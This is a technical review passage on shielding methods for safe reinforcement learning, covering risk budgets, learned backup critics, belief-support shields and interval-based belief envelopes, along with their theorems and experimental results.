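A neural network has a fixed number of outputs, but the number of permitted mixes varies from state to state, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues had to adapt the shield. Their network in effect outputs a preferred action and an alternative. If the preferred action fits the budget, the agent takes it. If only the alternative fits, the program gives the preferred action as much probability as the budget allows, such as the 12% at the second junction. If neither fits, the program uses a weighted average of the permitted mixes.

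The software wraps the training environment. Its documentation, *Probabilistic Shielding*, explains that the wrapper adds the current budget to the agent's observations and adjusts the proposed actions, so a standard learning algorithm works without changes.

The experiments used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, in small simulated environments.

| Environment | States relevant to safety | Steps per run | Safety threshold | Training steps |
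|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 40 | 0.1% | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, small grid | 81 | 100 | 5% | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, large grid | 900 | 250 | 5% | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing, two maps | 400 each | 600 | 1% | 200,000 |
| PAC-MAN, one ghost | over 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 500,000 |

In media streaming, the agent tries to keep a data buffer from running empty and may use the faster of two download speeds in at most half of the steps. In the colour bomb grids, it looks for coloured reward zones and avoids bombs. In bridge crossing, it has to get past a field of lava. Each move in the grids has a 4% or 10% chance of going in a wrong direction, so moving next to a hazard is risky.

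The researchers compared the shielded agent with unshielded PPO and with two methods that learn to satisfy a constraint from experience. PPO-Lagrangian adds a penalty for violations and adjusts its weight during training. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) changes the policy in small steps that it estimates will satisfy the constraint.

The shielded agent stayed within the threshold throughout training in every environment. It also reached the maximum reward of 1, or almost 1, in the colour bomb and bridge environments. It learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO in most cases and much more slowly at the bridge, where an agent that ignores safety walks straight ahead. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO appeared to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward in any environment.

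Since the theorem already guarantees safety in these simulations, the experiments mainly test how well the agent learns under the shield. The learning results are encouraging, but the comparison with PPO-Lagrangian and CPO is uneven because the shielded agent received the exact probabilities of every event relevant to safety, while the other two had to learn the dangers by trial and error.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that the two methods did badly because the thresholds were so strict. When they repeated the experiments with a threshold of 50%, CPO found the best policy in media streaming and the small colour bomb grid, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian failed in both. At the bridge and in the large colour bomb grid, neither method converged within a million steps. Strict thresholds therefore can't be the whole explanation, and poor settings for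 these tasks may have contributed.

The authors acknowledge that adding a budget enlarges the set of states and actions, which may slow learning, and that knowing the safety-relevant probabilities is a strong assumption. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the method to handle cases where these probabilities have to be learned from data.

### A learned estimate instead of a model

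*ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) keeps the budget but does not need a model of the environment. The method, also called ProSh, is meant for environments such as simulated robots, where positions and speeds vary continuously and nobody has written down the transition probabilities.

In ProSh, each action has a cost of zero or more, for example 1 whenever a robot touches an obstacle. The agent must keep its expected total cost, discounted by a factor γ < 1 per step, below a limit d. The guarantee therefore concerns the average cost over many runs, not the probability that a run contains a violation.

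ProSh replaces minimal risks with a backup critic, a neural network that estimates the lowest expected future cost Q(s, a) after taking action a in state s. The action with the lowest estimate is the backup action. The agent assigns a budget y to each action it might take, which must be at least Q(s, a). If the budgets average no more than the current budget x, the shield does not change the agent's choice. If they average more, the shield mixes in the backup action with just enough probability to bring the average down to x. If x is below the lowest estimate, the agent takes the backup action.

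Without a model, the agent can't list the possible next states and divide the budget among them. ProSh uses a fixed rule instead. After action a leads to state s′, the new budget x′ is

x′ = Q(s′) + (y − Q(s, a)) / γ

where Q(s′) is the lowest estimate over the actions available in s′. Each next state thus receives its own estimated minimum plus the same surplus, which is whatever the agent assigned to the action beyond the estimated minimum.

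The vehicle example illustrates the drawback of this rule. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1, there is no discounting, and the estimates are exact. The risky action at the first junction has an expected cost of at least 0.19, so a budget of 0.2 leaves a surplus of 0.01. If the vehicle survives, its budget at the second junction is 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11. Under the known-model method it would be 0.111, because that method allocates none of the surplus to the crash outcome. The vehicle can therefore take the risky action again with a probability of only 11% under ProSh, compared with 12% under the known-model method.

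The loss is small here, but it can be larger when the budget is much more useful after one outcome than after another. For this reason, the paper proves optimality only for deterministic environments, where each action has a single outcome and the budget does not have to be divided. In these environments, as the estimates become exact, some shielded policy earns at least as much as the best policy within the limit, while exceeding the limit by an amount that shrinks to zero. For random environments, the paper proposes learning how valuable extra budget is in each next state, but leaves this to future work.

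### How accurate the estimate has to be

Let Δ be the largest error of the backup critic over all states and actions. If the starting budget x₀ is at least the estimated minimum, the expected discounted cost of any shielded policy is at most

x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

The budget rule uses two estimates at every step, each wrong by up to Δ, so each step can add as much as 2Δ to the cost. Summed over all steps with discount factor γ, the added cost is at most 2Δ / (1 − γ).

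In the experiments γ was 0.995, which makes the extra term 400 times Δ. An error of 0.025 anywhere in the environment would raise the bound by 10, which was the entire cost limit in most of the tasks. The bound holds at every stage of training, but it means little early on, when the critic is inaccurate. Designers can compensate by starting with a smaller budget, but they would need to know Δ to choose the right margin. The paper cites results showing that Δ shrinks to zero under certain conditions, such as learning a separate value for each state and action in a finite environment with enough exploration. The results for neural networks rest on stronger assumptions, such as a very large network that stays close to its initial weights during training.

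Exploration weakens the guarantee further. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025), the longer version of the work, extends the bound to an agent that takes an arbitrary action with a small probability at each step. With γ = 0.995, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a probability of 1%, the formula adds about 134 to the bound. The total cost can never exceed 200 in that case, so the extended bound is of little practical use. The paper's program also adds noise to every action rather than to a few, which the extension doesn't clearly cover.

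### Simulated robots

The longer version tests ProSh on six tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robots with safety constraints. Because the guarantee depends on the backup critic, the program regularly switches to the backup policy partway through a run to collect data on that policy's costs. The five comparison methods include CPO, FOCOPS (which also restricts changes to the policy) and a version of Sauté RL based on PPO.

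| Task | Cost limit | Cost of ProSh during training | Reward of ProSh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah: run without speeding | 10 | below the limit throughout | higher than CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Sauté |
| Hopper: hop without speeding | 10 | below the limit throughout | lower than PPO-Sauté, which was also safe |
| Point Circle: circle inside a boundary | 10 | below the limit after a few steps | similar to CPO and FOCOPS, which broke the limit |
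| Car Circle: the same with a wheeled robot | 10 | below the limit after a few steps | slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS, which broke the limit |
| Point Goal: reach a target past hazards | 5 | below the limit on average, though the authors class it as unsafe | lower than CPO and FOCOPS, which broke the limit |
| Car Goal: the same with a wheeled robot | 5 | below the limit on average, but above it within one standard deviation | slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS, which broke the limit |

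PPO-Sauté was the only other method with a comparable safety record. On the two Goal tasks it was safer than ProSh but earned almost no reward, as expected of a method that applies its allowance to each run separately. ProSh balanced safety and reward better in most of the tasks, though not in Hopper.

Each result comes from only three training runs, and the paper reports costs and rewards but not the accuracy of the backup critic. The low costs show that budgets work well in these tasks even with a learned estimate, but not that the estimate was accurate enough for the theorem to guarantee those costs.

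## The case for zero risk in every state the agent might be in

Designers of a δ-shield or a risk budget must know how likely each outcome of an action is, or learn estimates that are accurate enough. If the state is hidden, they must also know how often the sensors give each reading in each state. Measuring these probabilities takes a lot of data, but an engineer often knows from the start what can and can't happen. For example, an engineer may know that a rover whose wheels slip can move two cells instead of one, but never ten.

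Carr and colleagues build shields that use only this knowledge of what is possible. Requiring zero risk in every state the agent can't rule out is strict, but the guarantee holds even if none of the model's probabilities are known. The theory and algorithms behind the shield come mainly from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020).

### Updating the belief support

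After action a and observation z, the belief support B becomes

B′ = { s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | s′) > 0 }

The possible transitions, without their probabilities, form the model's transition graph.

Junges and colleagues illustrate their method with a small maze. The goal is cell 10, and cells 9 and 11 are unsafe.

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | wall | 7 | wall | 8 |
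| 9 (unsafe) | wall | 10 (goal) | wall | 11 (unsafe) |

The agent moves one cell at a time, and its sensor shows only which directions are open. Cells 6, 7 and 8 look the same because each is open to the north and south. Cells 2 and 4 also look the same.

Suppose the agent starts in cell 6, 7 or 8 and doesn't know which. Going south would take it to the goal from cell 7 but to an unsafe cell from the other two. If it goes north, it arrives in cell 1, 3 or 5, each of which gives a different sensor reading. A reading of "open to the west, east and south" reduces the support to cell 3. The agent can then go south to cell 7, where the sensor gives the same reading as at the start. The support now contains only cell 7, so going south again is safe. A shield that used only the current reading couldn't have distinguished the two situations.

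### Why the probabilities don't matter

The result that only the support matters for a zero-risk requirement has a short proof. A policy chooses its actions from past actions and observations, so it has a definite risk for each state in which the agent might really start. Its risk under a belief b is the average of these risks:

risk from b = Σ b(s) · risk from s

No term in the sum can be negative, so the sum is zero only if the risk is zero from every state in the support, that is, every state with b(s) > 0. Another belief with the same support weights these states differently, but the average risk is still zero, so the same policy works for both beliefs.

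The exact values of the transition probabilities don't matter, for a similar reason. A run that ends in an unsafe state has a positive probability exactly when each of its steps is possible, however unlikely.

Ruling out states never makes the agent's task harder, because a policy with no risk from any state in a support also has none from any state in a subset of that support. Adding states can make the task harder. Suppose a trap lies behind one of two doors. An agent that knows which door hides the trap can take the other one, but an agent that doesn't know has to find out more before it can safely take either.

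### The requirement and the shield

Carr and colleagues consider two requirements. Under an avoid requirement, the agent must have zero probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Under a reach-avoid requirement, it must also reach a goal state with probability 1. This second condition is slightly weaker than requiring every run to reach the goal. For example, someone who keeps tossing a coin will get heads with probability 1, although an endless series of tails is conceivable.

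A belief support is winning if a single policy meets the requirement from every state in it. A winning region is a set of winning supports. The shield allows an action only if the resulting support is in the winning region whatever the agent observes next.

In the maze, the shield blocks south when the support is {6, 7, 8}, because the agent could end up in cell 9 or 11. It allows north, because the next support will be {1}, {3} or {5}, and the agent can reach the goal safely from each.

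As with the classical shield, the agent stays safe because no permitted action can lead outside the winning region. The same argument works when states are hidden because the update removes a state from the support only if the agent can't be there. The support therefore always contains the true state, and a winning support contains no unsafe states.

### Dead ends and endless detours

A shield that enforces only the avoid requirement can let the agent enter a dead end. For example, a delivery robot might roll down a ramp too steep to climb back up. If nothing at the bottom can damage the robot, it will meet the avoid requirement forever but never deliver its package.

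Carr and colleagues also warn that an avoid shield may block every action if the program has found only part of the winning region and every action might take the agent out of that part. Junges and colleagues therefore require the region to be deadlock-free, which means that every support in it has at least one action that is certain to keep the agent inside. This requirement is enough when the agent only has to avoid unsafe states.

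For a reach-avoid requirement, the region must be productive, meaning that from each support, some finite sequence of actions can lead to the goal with no risk of the agent leaving the region along the way. This condition excludes the bottom of the ramp, so the shield would stop the robot from rolling down.

Even with a productive region, the shield can't force the agent to make progress. In the maze, an agent could walk back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever without attempting a forbidden action. Junges and colleagues therefore require the policy to be fair, meaning that in every support it visits infinitely often, it takes every permitted action infinitely often. They prove that any fair policy that obeys the shield reaches the goal with probability 1.

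The argument is simplest for an agent that gives each permitted action at least some fixed probability. Because there are finitely many supports and each has a path to the goal, there are a number of steps n and a probability p > 0 such that the agent, wherever it is, reaches the goal within the next n steps with probability at least p. The probability that it misses the goal in k consecutive blocks of n steps is therefore at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

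However, p can be tiny, so the theorem sets no time limit. With n = 20 and p = 0.001, the theorem would allow an average wait of up to 20,000 steps. Carr and colleagues note that designers can also compute shields that guarantee the agent arrives within a set number of steps.

Most learning agents meet the fairness condition because they choose actions partly at random, but a trained agent that always takes the action it rates highest generally doesn't. The shield still keeps such an agent safe, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will reach the goal.

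### Computing the winning region

The maze is small enough to solve by hand. The agent always knows its current sensor reading, so only cells with the same reading can belong to the same support. This leaves 20 possible supports. Six contain cell 9 or 11, and the other 14 are winning.

Larger problems have too many supports to list. One test problem with only 37 states has about 1.1 billion. Junges and colleagues present two ways to deal with this.

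One method turns the POMDP into an ordinary MDP whose states are the supports. A support counts as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state, and as a goal if it contains only goal states. The agent always knows its support, so nothing is hidden in the new model and a standard model checker can find the winning region. The probabilities are irrelevant, so the program can use any positive number for each possible transition.

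To avoid listing the supports one by one, the program represents each support as a row of bits, with one bit for each state of the POMDP. It stores sets of these rows in a decision diagram, a data structure that saves space by merging repeated parts. It also splits each transition into two steps, first selecting an observation that the action could produce and then updating all the bits to match it. This symbolic method finds the complete winning region, but it exceeded the limit of 15 minutes or 6 gigabytes of memory on nine of the twelve test problems.

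The other method searches for simple policies in the original POMDP and gradually collects the supports from which they win. It uses a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a list of logical constraints. In each round, the solver looks for a policy that depends only on the current observation, together with a set of states that the policy covers. The constraints are:

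- The policy takes at least one action for each observation.
- No covered state is unsafe.
- If the policy may take an action in a covered state, it also covers every state to which that action can lead.
- Every covered state has a number, called its rank, and unless the state is a goal, the policy can move from it to a state with a lower rank.

The last constraint excludes policies that stay safe by looping forever without reaching the goal, because a falling rank must eventually lead to the goal. The covered states that share an observation form a winning support, since the same policy works from each of them.

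In the first round, the solver might find a policy that goes south whenever both north and south are open. The policy goes east from cell 1, west from cell 5 and south from cell 3. In cells 2 and 4, which look the same, it goes east or west at random until it reaches cell 3. It covers cells 1 to 5, 7 and 10, with ranks that fall from 4 in the top corners to 0 at the goal. It can't cover cell 6 or 8, because going south from either leads to an unsafe cell.

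The program saves this policy, and the solver can use it as a shortcut in the next round. Taking the shortcut counts as reaching the goal if the saved policy wins from there, and as reaching an unsafe state if it doesn't. The solver can now find a policy that goes north from cell 6, 7 or 8 and then takes the shortcut. This policy wins from {6, 7, 8} and from every smaller set of these cells, which completes the 14 winning supports.

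Neither policy uses memory, but an agent that follows one and then the other acts as if it had memory. It goes north from cell 7 if it has just started and south if it has come from cell 3. By combining simple policies in this way, the program can often avoid searching directly for complicated ones.

The program stops when the solver finds no new winning supports. Junges and colleagues prove that the region is winning and productive after every round, so a designer can also stop early and use a stricter shield. For a rover that must manage its battery, the program took two seconds to cover the starting position and produced a region of about 8 million supports. Running it to the end took six seconds and produced about 120 billion supports, which gave the rover far more freedom.

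The solver method finished on all twelve test problems, taking between 2 seconds and about 13 minutes. It can miss supports from which only a more complicated policy wins, which would make the shield stricter than necessary but not unsafe. Junges and colleagues report that the solver method found the maximal region on their test problems, but the symbolic method, which guarantees the maximal region, finished on only three of them.

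The winning region is also useful for agents that don't learn. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) applies the same solver method to agents that plan their actions during the run.

### What the designer has to know

Carr and colleagues call a model without probabilities a partial model. They prove two theorems about how accurate it has to be:

- For a reach-avoid requirement, a shield computed from the partial model is valid if the model has exactly the same possible transitions as the real environment.
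- For an avoid requirement, the shield is valid if the partial model includes every real transition, even if it also includes some that never occur.

One sentence in their paper reverses the condition for avoid shields, but the formal definition that the theorem uses requires the model to include every real transition.

If the model includes a transition that does not exist in the environment, an avoid shield can only become more cautious. The extra transition adds states to the support and outcomes to actions, which can make the shield block more actions but never permit new ones. If the model omits a real transition, the agent may reach an unsafe state that is unreachable in the model. It may also reach a state outside the support, and the shield then bases its decisions on the wrong states.

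A reach-avoid shield can fail if its model includes a transition that doesn't exist in reality, because the only route to the goal may depend on that transition. Suppose a locked door sometimes opens in the model but never opens in reality. The shield may then let the agent enter a room with no other exit. The agent will stay safe, but it will keep trying the door forever and never reach the goal.

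Both theorems assume that the list of possible observations in each state is correct, so overlooking a rare sensor error can also cause the program to discard the true state. Still, listing what can happen is usually easier than measuring how often it happens, and the designer of an avoid shield can include any doubtful case.

### Experiments with and without the shield

Carr and colleagues tested their reach-avoid shields in six simulated grid environments.

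| Environment | Task | States | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | Find out which rocks are valuable, then collect and deliver one | 331 | 19 seconds |
| Refuel | Cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or emptying the battery | 270 | 6 seconds |
| Evade | Reach a door before a faster robot catches the agent | 4,232 | 142 seconds |
| Avoid | Reach the far corner while keeping away from patrolling robots | 5,976 | 167 seconds |
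| Intercept | Catch a robot before it leaves the grid | 4,705 | 116 seconds |
| Obstacle | Leave a maze with traps, from an uncertain starting position | 37 | 2 seconds |

The agent sees only part of each environment. In Obstacle, for example, it can detect a trap or the exit only when it is already there. Rewards are rare, so the agent may act for a long time before it learns whether it is doing well.

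The experiments used five neural-network learning algorithms: PPO, DQN, DDQN, a version of SAC for discrete actions, and REINFORCE, which updates its policy after complete episodes. The table shows the number of safety violations with REINFORCE over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six environments. Each episode can have at most one violation.

| Use of the shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
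|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield suddenly removed | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield gradually removed | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent broke the safety requirement in about 63% of its training episodes, and it kept breaking it after training. The shielded agent never broke the requirement. This shows that the software works, but the theorems already guaranteed the result because the simulation and the shield used the same transition graph.

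The shielded agents also completed their tasks more often. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) repeats the violation counts for agents with and without a shield and adds success rates. With a shield, 90% of runs succeeded during learning and 95% afterwards, compared with 25% and 40% without one. This later paper describes only four of the six environments, so it isn't clear which ones these rates cover.

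### Why shielded agents learn faster

An agent learns little from an episode that ends in an early crash. In Obstacle, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it couldn't crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps. It therefore received the exit reward far more often, and REINFORCE learned much faster.

Ruling out dead ends helps too. Carr and colleagues describe an environment with three regions. One is harmless but doesn't contain the goal, one always leads to the goal, and one carries a small risk of disaster. An agent that chooses a region at random picks the right one only a third of the time. It may also take a long time to learn that the risky region is bad, especially if it contains a shorter path to a reward. A reach-avoid shield permits only the region that always leads to the goal.

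In Avoid, the unshielded agent learned to hide in a corner where the patrolling robots couldn't catch it. Its average reward was about −100, while the best possible was 991.

Most of these difficulties came from the hidden state. When Carr and colleagues let the agent see the full state, REINFORCE quickly found the best policy in all six environments, even without a shield. They also gave the agent extra rewards for getting closer to its target, which sped up early learning but could worsen the final result and seemed to encourage unshielded agents to take risks.

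The shield didn't solve every learning problem. DQN and DDQN still struggled to find the best policy in Intercept. In Evade, an agent that chose actions at random reached the door in about 1% of episodes without the shield and only 8% with it. By the theorem, this agent would eventually reach the door, but an episode ends after a fixed number of steps.

### Knowing the belief support is not enough

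The shield needs the belief support to make its decisions, so Carr and colleagues also tested whether an agent given the support as an extra input could stay safe without a shield. The extra input helped the agent learn. In Obstacle, a shielded agent without it needed roughly 2,000 episodes to learn how its observations related to its possible positions, while one that received the support learned quickly.

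However, the extra input didn't make unshielded agents safe. The support summarises what has already happened, but the agent still has to learn what its actions can lead to. Suppose switching on a light is harmless unless there is a gas leak. If the support shows whether a leak is possible, the agent can learn to treat the two cases differently, but it may have to cause an explosion before it does.

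Even a trained agent may choose a risky action because it estimates that the action has a higher value. At one point in Obstacle, a DQN agent estimated the value of going south at 784, compared with 733 for its next best option. Going south was much better in some of the cells where the agent might have been, but risked a collision in others. The agent went south twice and hit a trap.

In another test, an unshielded agent received the current observation, the support and a list of the actions the shield would have allowed. It could ignore the list, and it did far worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation.

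### Removing the shield after training

A designer may eventually want to remove the shield, because it may be too strict for a task where an occasional violation is acceptable, and because a neural network is easier to analyse without a shield. An agent trained with the support as an input would still need the program that computes the support.

Suddenly removing the shield worked badly because the agent had relied on it to block dangerous actions and hadn't learned to avoid all of them itself. This agrees with the online shielding experiments by Könighofer and colleagues, in which agents trained with a shield usually learned less safe policies. In Carr and colleagues' experiments, though, the agent still had fewer violations than one that had never had a shield, and it earned higher rewards because it had already experienced reaching the goal.

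To remove the shield gradually, the researchers applied it at each step with a probability that fell from 1 to 0. The agent occasionally took a forbidden action and received the penalty, while the shield still prevented most accidents. This reduced the average number of violations during learning from 1,867 to 27, and rewards stayed close to those of an agent with a permanent shield. The method may be useful to a designer who can tolerate a few accidents in training, but the agent no longer had a safety guarantee, and 5 violations remained after learning.

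### Where zero risk costs the agent most

In Evade, the shield mostly blocked actions with a very small chance of a collision. Unshielded agents that took these actions rarely collided, so the shield barely improved their performance. In Refuel, the shield made the rover turn back to recharge whenever it might otherwise run out of power. When episodes were very short, the shielded rover never reached its target, while an unshielded one often got there in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery. With longer episodes, the shielded rover had time for several attempts and this disadvantage disappeared.

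A noisier sensor can leave the shield with no action to permit. Scarbro and Mangal tested a belief-support shield on their taxiing aircraft, whose neural network often mistakes one position for another. No winning support existed, so the shield blocked nearly every run from the first step.

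## The case for acting on how likely each hidden state is

A belief-support shield stops a vehicle whether the probability that the way is clear is 99.9% or 50%. Scarbro and Mangal object that such a shield discards the information that makes action possible. When a noisy sensor leaves several possible positions that need different steering corrections, no single correction is safe in all of them, even if one position is far more likely. They propose accepting a small, stated probability of being wrong about the state.

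### Weighting a shield by the belief

The construction starts from a base shield, which is an ordinary shield for an agent that can see the state. For each state s, it gives a list Ω(s) of permitted actions. An agent that can't see the state can still add up the probabilities of all the states in which the base shield would permit an action a:

φ_a(b) = Σ b(s), summed over the states s for which Ω(s) contains a

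The new shield permits a if φ_a(b) is at least β, a threshold between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.

In the obstacle example, the base shield permits waiting in both states but permits going ahead only if the way is clear. Waiting therefore always scores 1, and going ahead scores the probability that the way is clear. That probability is 0.9 before any reading, 0.977 after one reading of "clear" and 0.995 after two. If β is 0.99, the vehicle may go ahead after the second reading, whereas a belief-support shield would never permit it to go ahead.

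If β is 1, the base shield must allow an action in every state of the support, however likely each state is. If β is below 1, it limits the probability that the base shield would forbid the action in the actual state. β alone does not limit the probability of a crash, which also depends on how much risk the base shield allows.

The calculation for two readings assumes that the sensor's errors are independent given the state. If the first reading was wrong because the obstacle has the same colour as the road, a second image from the same spot will probably be wrong too, so it provides much less evidence than the calculation of 0.995 assumes. To model this dependence, the designer would have to include the obstacle's colour in the hidden state.

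*Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021) uses beliefs differently, by attaching rules directly to actions. Each rule describes the beliefs that justify its action. The shield allows an action if the current belief satisfies the rule or is close enough to a belief that does. If no action passes, the shield falls back on a default safe action.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) uses no cut-off. Its shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose an agent would go ahead with probability 0.8 and wait with probability 0.2, the way is clear with probability 0.5, and waiting is always safe. The products are 0.4 and 0.2, so the shielded agent goes ahead two-thirds of the time. A neural network can supply the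 safety probabilities, and the calculation is differentiable, so the agent can learn through it. But the agent still drives towards an obstacle a third of the time, whereas any β above 0.5 would stop it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) adds that this kind of shield normally checks only the next action, and that extending the logic program to later steps can be cumbersome.

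### A base shield from an invariant set

The base shield can come from any method that lists permitted actions for each visible state. Scarbro and Mangal mainly use a probabilistically controlled invariant set, a concept from control theory. *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (Gao, Johansson and Xie, 2019) defines it as a set C of states such that, from every state in C, some policy keeps the system inside C for N steps with probability at least ε. If ε is 1, the system can stay in C with certainty, as in the classical winning region.

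The algorithm for finding C starts with all the safe states. For each state, it computes the highest probability of staying inside the set for N steps. It then removes the states where this probability is below ε and repeats with the smaller set. In a finite model it stops after finitely many rounds, and Gao and colleagues prove that the result is the largest such set.

The algorithm has to repeat the check because removing one state can make others fail. Suppose a drone can be near a wall, at a middle distance or far away, and the designer requires a single step to keep it in the set of allowed positions with probability at least 0.9. Near the wall, even the best action hits it with probability 0.2, so the algorithm removes that position in the first round. At the middle distance, the wind pushes the drone near the wall with probability 0.15. Since that position is no longer allowed, the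 middle distance fails in the second round. From far away, the drone drifts to the middle with probability only 0.05, so the far position stays. If the algorithm stopped after one round, the drone could still drift from the middle to a position where no action meets the 0.9 requirement.

Gao and colleagues also define a version in which the system must be able to stay inside the set forever with probability ε. Such a set always contains a smaller set in which the system can stay with certainty, so if every position carries some unavoidable risk at each step, only the version with a finite number of steps can be used.

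To turn C into a base shield, Scarbro and Mangal permit an action if the next state is in C with probability at least γ:

Ω(s) = all actions a with Σ P(s′ | s, a) ≥ γ, summed over the states s′ in C

As long as γ is no higher than ε, every state in C has at least one permitted action, because a policy's probability of staying in C for the first step is at least its probability of staying there for all N steps. But setting γ equal to ε loses much of the set's safety guarantee. If some policy can stay in C for 20 steps with probability 0.9, a base shield with γ = 0.9 permits a 10% risk of leaving at every step, and the guaranteed probability of staying for 20 steps falls to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A designer would therefore want γ close to 1, and it is exactly 1 in Scarbro and Mangal's four test environments.

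### The base shield assumes that the agent will see

A base shield also assumes that the agent will see the state at every later step. Suppose again that a trap lies behind one of two doors. The doors are in a room whose entrance locks behind the agent, and nothing in the room shows which door is safe. The base shield permits entering the room whichever door hides the trap, because an agent that could see the trap would take the other door. Entering therefore scores 1 and passes for any β. Once the agent is inside, each door scores only 0.5. With β = 0.99 the shield blocks both doors, and if the agent can't stay in the room either, the shield has no action left to permit.

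Carr and colleagues' shield avoids this problem because its winning region accounts for what the agent will be able to find out. The β test doesn't account for this, and raising β doesn't help. The obvious remedy is to compute the shield over beliefs from the start, but Scarbro and Mangal deliberately don't do this because the calculation scales badly once the sensor's error rates are themselves uncertain.

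### Intervals instead of exact sensor probabilities

Designers rarely know a sensor's error rates exactly. Scarbro and Mangal assume that the transition probabilities are known, but they replace each observation probability O(z | s) with an interval estimated from labelled data, which gives an interval POMDP. The probability, over random draws of the data, that every interval contains its true value is at least λ, the confidence level.

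For each state, the observation probabilities must add up to 1, which can narrow an interval. If a sensor has only two possible readings, and their intervals are 0.65 to 0.95 and 0.10 to 0.30, the first probability must lie between 0.70 and 0.90.

When the sensor's probabilities are given as intervals, each sensor model that fits the intervals gives its own belief for the same history. The agent therefore has a set of beliefs, and an action must score at least β under all of them.

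Suppose the obstacle sensor reads "clear" with a probability between 0.90 and 0.98 if the way is clear, and between 0.1 and 0.4 if it is blocked. A "clear" reading is weakest as evidence when the first probability is 0.90 and the second is 0.4. After three such readings, the lowest possible probability that the way is clear is

0.9 · 0.90³ / (0.9 · 0.90³ + 0.1 · 0.4³) ≈ 0.990

| "Clear" readings | Probability of a clear way, exact sensor model | Lowest value with intervals | Highest value with intervals |
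|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.977 | 0.953 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.9999 |

With β = 0.99, the vehicle has to wait for a third reading. That wait is the only disadvantage of not knowing the error rates in this example, and it is small because the vehicle can take more readings without penalty. Needing extra readings could matter more for a moving aircraft, which can't stop to collect them.

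The set of beliefs also depends on whether the unknown probabilities stay the same from step to step. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a delivery drone. A dented rotor blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, while wind makes the probability change over time. For many models with visible states, the two assumptions give the same optimal value, but Bovy and colleagues prove that the values can differ when the state is hidden.

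Scarbro and Mangal let the observation probabilities change at every step, anywhere within their intervals. This includes every fixed sensor model, so the shield remains valid if the true probabilities never change, but the shield can be stricter than necessary. If the obstacle sensor reads "clear" once and then "blocked", the probability that the way is clear is at least 42% under any fixed model and at least 31% if the probabilities may change between readings. For a run of identical readings, as in the table, both assumptions give the same minimum probability.

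### Enclosing the beliefs with linear programs

The set of beliefs is a range of numbers when there are two hidden states, but a shape in many dimensions when there are more. Every corner of this shape can produce many new ones at the next step, because a different choice of interval endpoints may be the worst for each state. The number of corners can therefore grow exponentially with the number of steps.

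In *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021) faced the same difficulty with a monitor that estimates the risk to a landing aircraft from noisy readings of a ground vehicle's position. The uncertainty came from the vehicle's unpredictable movements, and they showed that tracking every possible belief can take exponential memory. Their faster alternative analyses the whole sequence of readings together. Scarbro and Mangal want to avoid reanalysing the whole history at each step, so they keep a simpler set, called a belief envelope, that is certain to contain all the possible beliefs.

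Their envelope is a box that records a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state. After every action and observation, the program computes a new box by linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. The unknowns are the old belief b, which may lie anywhere in the old box, and the probability w(s) of the observation in each state, which may lie anywhere in its interval. The constraints follow the steps of Bayes' rule:

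1. The program predicts where the action has taken the agent: y(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s). This is already linear.
2. It weights each state by the observation: u(s) = w(s) · y(s). This is not linear, because both factors are unknown, so the program replaces the equation with four linear inequalities.
3. It divides by the total: b′(s) = u(s) / Σ u. Division isn't linear either, but multiplying all the unknowns by 1 / Σ u turns the problem into a linear one with the same answer.
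4. It finds the largest and smallest possible b′(s) for each state, which become the limits of the new box.

The inequalities in the second step come from simple products. If y is at least L and w is at least w⁻, then (y − L) · (w − w⁻) can't be negative. Multiplying this out and writing u for y · w gives

u ≥ w⁻ · y + L · w − L · w⁻

where L and w⁻ are known numbers, so the inequality is linear. Using the upper limits in the same way gives the other three. Every true product satisfies all four, so the program never loses a belief that the agent might really have.

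The shield tests each action with a final linear program that finds the lowest score φ_a(b) in the box, and it permits the action if that score is at least β. The box contains every possible belief, so its lowest score can't be higher than the lowest score among the possible beliefs. The shield may therefore block an acceptable action, but it can't permit one that scores below β under a possible belief.

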